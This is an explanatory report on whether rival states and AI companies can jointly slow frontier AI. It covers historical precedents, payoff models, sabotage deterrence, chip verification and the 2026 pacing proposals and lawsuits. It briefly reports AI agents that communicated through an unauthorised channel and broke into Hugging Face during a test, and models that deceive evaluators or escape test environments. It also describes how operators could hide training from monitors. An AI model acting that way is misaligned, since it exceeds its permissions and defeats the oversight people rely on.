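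These cases show that no single inventor is indispensable. If Hall had given up, Héroult would still have made aluminium cheap. But nobody asked either man to stop, so the example does not show what would have happened if everyone able to discover the process had agreed not to look for it. It is good evidence that one AI developer cannot prevent a technology by refusing to build it, but weak evidence about whether rivals could restrain it together.

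Barnett and colleagues also list bans that failed. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press, Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery, and the United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. In all three cases, one government or group of governments tried to keep a technology from others who wanted it, so none tested an agreement among rivals.

They recognise two apparent exceptions, nuclear power and human cloning. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas do nearly the same job. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and several countries built them. Human cloning would take decades or even centuries to give a country a competitive advantage, so one generation of refusing to pursue it proves little about whether rivals can show restraint. Their claim is therefore limited to technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military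 advantages". Advanced AI may well be one of these.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe described a mechanism that could make such a claim true. He argued in 2015 that people have real choices about technology on a small scale, but military and economic competition narrows what large groups can choose over long periods. In this version of Alexander's multipolar trap, a society that refuses a useful weapon risks conquest by a neighbour that adopts it. But no society falls behind if all the competitors refuse the weapon together.

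Even the strong version is compatible with pacing, which requires only delay, and Barnett and colleagues accept that people can sometimes delay or regulate a technology. If researchers needed five more years to make superintelligence safe, a five-year delay could decide whether it was safe when it arrived, even if its arrival was inevitable. The order of inventions matters too. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies to Mechanize that people can develop some technologies before others, which could mean having better defences against cyberattacks before attackers become more capable.

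The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which makes sense only if people can change the pace. The invitation also gives the company a commercial interest in persuading readers that resistance is useless.

### Technologies that people delayed or left unused

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argues that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than determinists suppose. According to Grace, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria. Nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone.

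Her list also includes geoengineering, genetically modified food and the genetic modification of people. Countries with quite different cultures have avoided genetically modifying people without an explicit agreement, even though it might make them more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies there.

Grace's examples show that a technology can be extremely valuable and still develop slowly, but they are less informative about rival states. No government feared that a strep vaccine would give an enemy a military advantage, and penicillin advanced fastest once the Second World War gave governments a reason to hurry. Grace calls some of her examples guesses, and she wonders whether countries have held back on weapons of mass destruction out of caution or because such weapons are not very useful.

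More importantly, she argues that coordination does not always require a treaty. Nearly everyone avoids eating sand because they know they would gain nothing from it. If building a superintelligence would probably kill its builders, accurate information might achieve most of what an agreement would. Countries with similar fears might also pass similar laws without negotiating them. She criticises a habit of treating any pressure to build AI as irresistible, and any rule that cannot stop every project as worthless.

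### Five attempts at joint restraint

Some historical attempts resemble the case of AI more closely because the parties were rivals. These attempts differ in how many parties had to agree, how much each gave up, how easily others could detect cheating, what a cheater stood to lose, and whether a substitute was available.

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, in case the experiments created a new disease. As far as anyone knows, laboratories observed the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. This is the closest precedent for pacing, because the biologists stopped briefly to work out precautions and then continued. AI development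 also depends on a small community of experts, many of whom worry about the risks. But the biologists gave up only some months of work on a few kinds of experiment, before there was an industry with billions of dollars at stake.

The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, asked for much more. An international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activity, inspect every country and punish violations without being subject to a veto in the UN Security Council. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted those bombs destroyed first and rejected the proposed inspections and the loss of its veto. It tested its own bomb in 1949. Each side had wanted the other to take the first risk, and negotiators on AI could face the same difficulty. The leading country would want controls before it gave up its lead, and the others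 would fear that the controls would make the lead permanent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) likens the Baruch Plan to proposals for an international consortium to lead AI development, and notes that policymakers have shown little interest in these proposals.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that appeared to be civilian. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992. The United States had given up its germ weapons in 1969, partly because its nuclear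 weapons made them less useful. AI is hard to inspect for the same reason as biology, since a forbidden project can look like a legitimate one from outside. However, training a frontier model currently takes far more equipment than growing anthrax.

Nuclear arms control had better ways to detect cheating. From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. A 1987 treaty eliminated almost 2,700 missiles and allowed inspectors to visit the sites. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. Large data centres, like missile silos, are few and visible, and two great powers would again matter most. But each nuclear power kept enough weapons to retaliate, so modest cheating could not be decisive, whereas a state that secretly built a superintelligence might gain an advantage its rivals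 could not offset. Arms control has also been fragile. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

The most successful precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members stopped trading these chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and together they have eliminated about 99 percent of the chemicals. Scientists can check the result by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after China tightened enforcement. States could copy the trade measures for AI chips, which only a few companies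 make, but they couldn't detect a training run by measuring the air. The banned chemicals also had substitutes, so this case fits Barnett and colleagues' claim that technologies with substitutes are the easy ones to restrain.

| Attempt | Parties that mattered | What they gave up | Ease of detecting cheating | Penalty for cheating | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar | Perhaps a few hundred laboratories | Months of some research | Moderate; scientists publish and talk | Lost reputation, later lost funding | Other experiments |
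| Baruch Plan (never adopted) | Two great powers, then everyone | The bomb, and secrecy | Good on paper, with intrusive inspection | Punishment without a veto | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Many states | Little for the United States, more for the Soviet Union | Poor | A complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto | Nuclear weapons, for a few states |
| Nuclear arms control | Two great powers | Part of a very large arsenal | Good for missiles and silos | A renewed build-up by the other side | The weapons each side kept |
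| Montreal Protocol | A few large producers, then every state | Cheap and useful chemicals | Good, by measuring the air | Loss of trade | Other chemicals |
| Limits on superintelligence | A few companies, mostly in two states | Possibly enormous wealth and power | Fair for large sites, poor for small ones | Not yet agreed | Less powerful AI, for many civilian uses |

The agreements that worked required the parties to give up little, offered them a substitute, or left each able to survive the other's cheating. A lasting ban on superintelligence would probably have none of these advantages. A temporary limit on the largest training runs would be more like the early arms treaties and Asilomar, though it would require giving up more than Asilomar did. Five famous cases cannot show how often such agreements succeed, but they count against the idea that rivals never restrain a valuable technology.

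### Which game states are playing

Grace uses a simple game to question whether AI is an arms race. Two players each have wealth worth 10. Building a weapon costs 1, and a player that builds alone takes everything the other has. Each player therefore does better by building, regardless of what the other does. Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance of destroying both players' wealth. If the rival does nothing, building is worth −1 and doing nothing 0. If the rival builds, building is worth −6 and doing nothing −10. Each player now does better by making the same choice as the other, as in an assurance game.

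With her other numbers unchanged, the game becomes an assurance game once the chance of destruction is above 45 percent. Above 90 percent, a player does better by doing nothing even if its rival builds. In the earlier example of two developers, the assurance game begins at 17 percent because a catastrophe is worse relative to the prize. None of these figures is an estimate for the real world.

Katzke and Futerman call the contest between the United States and China a trust dilemma, also known as an assurance game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table prints each pair in an unusual order, but their argument requires this reading.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement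 could work even if verification were far from perfect.

The conclusion depends heavily on the low payoff for racing alone. If a lone racer got 8 instead of 2, a state would need to be 33 percent sure that its rival would hold back before doing the same. If a lone racer got 9.5, the state would need to be 67 percent sure, and with a payoff above 10 the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

They also say that states need less confidence in each other as the gap between joint restraint and a joint race widens, but this isn't always true. If a joint race became much more dangerous and holding back alone became worse by the same amount, states would need as much confidence as before. That could easily happen, because a rival's uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten a state whether or not the state had raced too.

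Roussel and colleagues also find that when one state is well ahead, it may pause because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the weaker state races because it sees a small chance to overtake the leader. In their model, mutual restraint is easier when winning brings less advantage and when states are unsure whether anyone can build a superintelligence. A breakthrough that removed this doubt could therefore make an agreement both more urgent and harder to reach.

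### The case for keeping a lead over China

If China would race whatever the United States did, racing would be the better choice for the United States even under Katzke and Futerman's payoffs. Some Americans who worry about AI therefore trust a technological lead more than an agreement. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Amodei and President Trump disagree about slowing AI development but agree on the need to keep China behind. Amodei wants democracies to have a lead "as large as possible" and supports stricter controls on chips and on the unauthorised copying of models' abilities.

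A lead can also help negotiators. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend extending the American lead, partly to buy time to manage the risks and partly to gain leverage in international talks. They also want the government to speed up work on verification, so that countries that distrust each other could make agreements. This position is more careful than simply racing because it gives the leader a reason to stop.

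Whether a race leads to war still depends on how China views a US lead. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state can race for a decisive military advantage without a serious risk of war only if its rivals do not understand what is at stake, cannot see the project, or think they can win. The first two are unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres, and the third would mean a close race with no certain winner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

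The United States may find a large lead hard to keep. NDTV reports that China has narrowed the gap in AI models despite American export controls, and that it can retaliate by restricting the rare earths used in missiles and drones. Even if the United States wanted only the general technological lead that Katzke and Futerman accept, it would have to convince China that it was not racing to superintelligence, which again requires some form of verification.

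### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state came close to dominating the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The group rejects both a race for monopoly and a voluntary moratorium. They think armed forces want exactly the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

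Sabotage would begin with spying and hidden interference, such as corrupting a training run. It could escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, to missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence is impractical, since an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They believe this form of deterrence already exists. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites two precedents: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's.

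The threat of sabotage could deter a developer from rushing even if the sabotage might fail. In the two-developer example with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, rushing against a careful rival is worth 7 and joint care is worth 5. If successful sabotage stops the project and leaves its owner with nothing, rushing is worth less than joint care once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 29 percent. Raising the prize from 10 to 100 would raise that threshold only to 43 percent.

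The calculation leaves out retaliation, which could turn sabotage into a war. It also assumes that the rival finds the project in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* similarly argues that stability requires each side to see enough of the other's work and be sufficiently able to disrupt it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better security could make hidden sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective. Deterrence would then rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable.

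To reduce these dangers, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states agree on which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish threatening projects from ordinary AI services. They expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand such inspections. But deterrence then needs much of the verification that they criticise a moratorium for lacking. It may be more a way to enforce an agreement than a replacement for one. They also do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

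### What inspectors could check

Training the most capable models takes a great many specialised chips, a lot of electricity and large buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into tracking new chips, checking that known chips are not used for anything forbidden, and finding hidden ones. They compare eight proposals and consider only whether the methods would work technically, not whether states would accept them.

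New chips are the easiest to control. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could count chips at the factory and follow each one to a registered data centre. If one party refused to cooperate, the others could withhold equipment or halt production.

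Inspectors could also begin counting chips and installing cameras at known data centres immediately if states let them in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests copying the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of checking a facility's design, in this case to rule out hidden rooms full of chips.

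Telling what the chips are doing is harder. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), companies could still run existing models but not carry out large-scale training. The treaty body could limit the speed of connections between chips, which matters much more for training than for running a finished model. It would also require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. The draft compares this requirement to the rule that American slaughterhouses may not operate without a government inspector on site.

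*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that software classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. That result comes from tests with cooperative operators, and the paper found no systematic test against operators who disguise their work. Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, for example.

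Suppose 10 of 1,000 data centres are secretly training a forbidden model, and the classifier is right 95 percent of the time about both honest and dishonest sites. It would flag nine or ten of the dishonest sites and about 50 honest ones, so roughly five in six alarms would be false. This could be good enough to help inspectors decide which sites to visit, but not to justify a punishment or an attack.

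Researchers worked on these weaknesses in 2026. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that chips already provide, and tests its classifier against operators who try to deceive it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current a chip draws, and its recordings include bursts of training hidden within the ordinary running of a model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway, still a schematic design, that would record a data centre's network traffic in a way both sides could trust.

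Hidden chips are the weakest point in verifying an agreement. The research group Epoch AI used public sources to look for large data centres and located sites with about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it could trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A million unaccounted-for chips could fill 200 sites of 5,000 chips each. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that sites of this size might carry out a large training run together.

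Several imperfect methods can still make cheating risky. If satellites, sales records and whistleblowers each had an independent 30 percent chance of exposing a secret project, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 66 percent. That is well above the 29 percent in the sabotage example, provided that exposure ends the project. But a government that hides a project well would probably defeat several methods at once. For instance, spreading the work over small sites would reduce the power each site used and the number of people who knew about it.

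An agreement becomes harder to enforce over time for two reasons. Untracked chips accumulate every year that no agreement is in place, and more efficient methods reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as that number falls, although most of the proposals they compare concentrate on monitoring known chips.

States could try to slow improvements in AI methods by restricting research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers having inspectors review training code and data, and using classifiers to scan what people ask AI systems to do. Researchers can run models on relatively few chips, so the classifiers would give high confidence only if they covered almost every relevant cluster in the world. They would also expose far more private and commercial information than counting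 chips does.

States may find the exposure that comes with monitoring harder to accept than the limits themselves. Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing enough to threaten a state's security. This would be much harder at a data centre that served both an army and a commercial developer. Katzke and Futerman therefore suggest keeping the computers that train the most advanced models separate from those that run military AI. They think a lack of political will is the larger obstacle.

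The United States and China have made some progress on a shared approach, and have agreed to open a dialogue on AI. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn AI commitments into specific claims that each could check through oversight, technical proofs or monitoring of infrastructure. It describes these methods as varying in maturity and needing more research and testing. After the agreement on dialogue, the Indian Express reported in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that Chinese guidance now names the danger of models that deceive evaluators or escape from test environments. But the guidance gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to keep monitoring a model during training, and in the United States such access is still only a proposal. A treaty with inspections would require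 both countries to give foreign inspectors access that their laws do not yet guarantee to domestic evaluators.

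## The attempts of 2026 to slow development jointly

In 2026 more than a thousand people who build frontier AI declared that competition kept companies from slowing down on their own. Over the following months several of their employers tried to slow down together, or at least discussed how to. If developers who recognise a coordination failure still cannot overcome it, the case for pessimism about steering AI development becomes much stronger.

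An attempt to slow the race can change what a developer gains by racing, for instance through a penalty, or it can make developers more confident that their rivals will hold back. In the earlier example of two developers competing for a prize worth 10, this reassurance is enough to slow the race when the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, but not when it is 10 percent.

### The statement of July

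In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control the results, and that society might then need to buy time. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing such research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

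Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and the start-up Thinking Machines, and senior staff at Google and Google DeepMind. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of the whole field. People leading AI development were therefore describing the race as a trap, much as its critics had.

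The lack of verification tools hinders states more than companies. Inspectors still cannot reliably find hidden chips in a rival country, but an American company can admit outside evaluators without any new technology. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

Schulman also said he signed because the statement helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It can help in an assurance game. At a 20 percent risk, a developer in the example has to be more than 80 percent sure that its rival will be careful before it is worth being careful itself. If the rival's chief scientist publicly admits to being afraid, that might raise the developer's confidence. But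 the statement did not penalize racing or reward waiting, so the gains from racing stayed the same.

### What changed Amodei's mind

In 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says a pause made little sense at the time because developers could not have used the extra months well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people with much skill. He compares studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal about how AI goes wrong.

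This is a reasonable argument about alignment research, but it leaves out institutions. Governments could have used a pause in 2023 to register chips, draft laws and rehearse inspections, none of which required a more capable model. The signatories in July 2026 were still asking for such tools.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind. From about the summer of 2026, AI advanced much faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. In July, during a test, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the break-in. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned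 swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. Anthropic's later delay of at least six weeks would provide only 6 to 12 percent of that time even if every rival matched it, so his goal depends on much more than one company's restraint.

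### The three steps of September

In the same essay, which he published on 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps that need not come in strict order:

- Embedded evaluators: every frontier developer gives a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents and helps to assess how the company trains its models.
- Coordination among democracies: frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle.
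- Global coordination: the United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as possible, and take the difficulty of verifying them seriously.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals on the same day. In his post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), Altman also promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms.

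Evaluators can make an agreement to slow down easier to keep, though they do not slow anyone down themselves. Suppose the two developers in the example meet repeatedly, at a 10 percent risk, and each will rush forever once it discovers the other cheating. If discovery takes one round, restraint is worthwhile when the chance of another round is at least 44 percent. If it takes two rounds, a cheater collects the extra profit twice, so the chance must be at least 67 percent. An evaluator inside the company could discover cheating much faster.

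That benefit comes only when developers have promised one another something that evaluators can check. As of September, they had promised to admit evaluators and had agreed in general terms that the field should slow down, but none had accepted a limit on its own development that was conditional on what the others did. The endorsements did not change how much a developer stood to gain from racing.

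Companies have given evaluators less access than Amodei and Altman promised. Mowshowitz writes that this access does some good, but that evaluators do not have everything an employee would have. Even companies with no misconduct to hide have trade secrets to protect. States have the same difficulty with arms inspectors, and here it arose even though the companies had chosen to invite the evaluators.

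### Amodei's principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei moved from voluntary steps to an outline for US legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes his five principles in some detail. They would apply to companies whose models are at or near the frontier:

- Companies assess a new frontier model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as when they release it. They also disclose serious incidents.
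- A government agency, or a third party that the government has approved, tests and audits models. The authorities can block a model that poses an unacceptable risk to society.
- Independent evaluators receive access like an employee's.
- After a large gain in capability, a company waits roughly 60 to 90 days before using the new model to make the next one more capable. The responsible agency can extend the wait.
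- A model that reaches a given level of capability has to meet matching standards of safety and security. If it does not, the authorities can stop its training or deployment.

Some of these proposals were several months old. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework from earlier in the year in which Anthropic called for mandatory third-party testing and an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. Amodei compared that agency to the one that certifies aircraft.

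The waiting period addresses the loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor. If the law applied to every competitor, nobody would fall behind by obeying it. But the company that finished training first would also finish waiting first, so companies would still race to finish training and could cut corners to do so.

The power to block a model would do more to change what a developer gains. In the example with a 10 percent risk, rushing would no longer benefit a developer if the authorities had more than a 29 percent chance of catching it in time and leaving it with nothing. The threshold for foreign sabotage is the same, but sabotage risks starting a war.

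A regulator would reach that threshold only if it could recognise a reckless developer, and Mowshowitz doubts that reports and audits would be enough to identify one. He thinks a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. He adds that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and keeps another that describes what it really intends to do.

### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

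A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) sets out their two principles. Developers should accept limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence, and these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers should also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

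They also describe the trap they think their company is in. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September at what it called a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports their view that common standards would keep careful developers from falling behind. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and asked other leading developers to make the same commitment.

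The idea of common limits came from an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published on 22 November. He proposed basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and a model that predicts better has a lower perplexity.

Exame reports OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki thinks new capabilities might appear between 0.68 and 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2. He does not know what they would be, and he does not present that range as the limit.

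A shared limit would have to be exact, because GPT-4 was far more useful than GPT-3.5 yet their scores differ by only 0.08. Each company also measures its models on different data. Training after the first stage can make a model more capable without changing its score from that stage, so developers that reached the limit might shift their competition to later training instead of slowing down. Pachocki recognises these problems and wants to combine several measures.

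OpenAI promised to publish its perplexity over time, even though this information is commercially sensitive. Publishing it gives rivals a better idea of where they stand, which may not always be helpful. Competitors in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues race harder when they discover that they are close, and Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are usually only months apart.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* finds that the two proposals of 30 November differ mainly in who decides. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's measure as a step toward a common yardstick, so the proposals could be combined.

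| | Amodei's principles | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | The law, through public authorities | Developers, by agreement |
| First limit | A wait of roughly 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successor | A threshold based on how well people can monitor models, at an unstated level |
| Who checks | A public agency, approved auditors and embedded evaluators | Not stated |
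| What happens to a company that breaks the rules | The authorities can stop its training or deployment | Not stated |

Neither proposal had legal force at the start of December. Amodei's would change what a developer gains by racing if Congress enacted it and a competent agency enforced it. OpenAI's would have that effect only if developers added a penalty, or if each was already willing to hold back once it could see the others holding back.

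### Whether the developers want the same outcome

Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it is possible to build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to answer Scott Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it.

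If Amodei would reject a pause even if everyone joined, then coordination failure is keeping Anthropic from a slower race, not from a halt. Someone who thinks only a halt is safe would then disagree with him about the goal, and better coordination would not settle that.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that safety experts think Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. The bill's supporters must define superintelligence clearly enough for a court to recognise it, though they don't have to decide how fast companies may safely approach it.

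### Antitrust law

The law may prevent AI companies from agreeing to slow down together. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and argue that a joint slowdown reduces the value of their subscriptions. They say the law does not let rivals "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

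Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs accept the need to slow down for safety. They object only to rivals acting together by private agreement. ETV Bharat adds that they have no objection to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. They cite the July statement as evidence that the coordination began months before September, although its signatories had asked for government support, not a private agreement.

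American law treats cooperation on safety differently from an agreement to produce less. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn an agreement among competitors to limit output without considering its benefits, but they are more willing to weigh the benefits of sharing information or setting a technical standard. Developers therefore run little legal risk when they warn each other about a security flaw, but much more when they promise each other not to train a larger model before June.

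A good motive may not make such a promise lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings and bridges. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is unreasonable. The AI companies could argue that a civilisation-scale catastrophe is different, but they would be asking a court to accept a kind of argument that the Supreme Court has already rejected.

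Many useful steps fall between the two examples. A shared safety standard is normally lawful, but one so strict that nobody could meet it for a year would work much like an agreement to stop. Limits like those Pachocki proposes could raise the same legal question, because developers would promise one another not to go beyond a certain level of capability until monitoring improved.

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law "for certain kinds of safety conversations", CBS News reports. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and needed no waiver to talk about it. Antitrust experts agreed that existing doctrines allow companies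 to coordinate on preventing catastrophic risks. Several cited an earlier statement by the US antitrust authorities that companies may share information on cybersecurity.

A slowdown is harder to defend than the safety work Lehane and the experts were talking about. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. That is a much larger request than Amodei's narrow waiver. According to the headline, the administration called the bid "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to create a barrier to keep out competitors.

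The lawsuit may still fail. The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and executives who praise the same essay have not necessarily made one. Altman's clearest promise was to admit evaluators, which does not reduce what customers receive. The defendants also kept releasing new models. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI did so, and that they said they planned to moderate the pace of that work, not stop it.

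SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and to invoke arbitration, but the plaintiffs opposed both attempts (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In mid-November the judge refused to separate it from the others (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision does not settle whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

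Even an unsuccessful suit can make cooperation less attractive. In the two-developer example at a 20 percent risk, each developer gets 5 if both are careful, while one that rushes against a careful rival gets 4. If keeping an agreement brought an expected legal cost of more than 1, each developer would prefer to break it, which would turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. American law lets successful antitrust plaintiffs recover three times their losses, so for companies with many millions of customers the expected cost could be large even if the chance of losing were small.

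The companies also face a suit with the opposite aim. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on 12 November several nonprofits asked a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI that can escape human control. The defendants are Meta and the four companies in the antitrust case. An order against all five would impose the joint restraint that they may be unable to arrange lawfully among themselves, though it would not bind developers in China. A federal law would also remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute have not made a private agreement.

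### Washington's response

President Trump did not accept that there was a danger to coordinate against. Tom's Hardware quotes him as calling the idea that AI will take over the world and destroy humanity a "HOAX". If he believes this, he is like the less worried developer in the earlier example, who rushes no matter what the others do.

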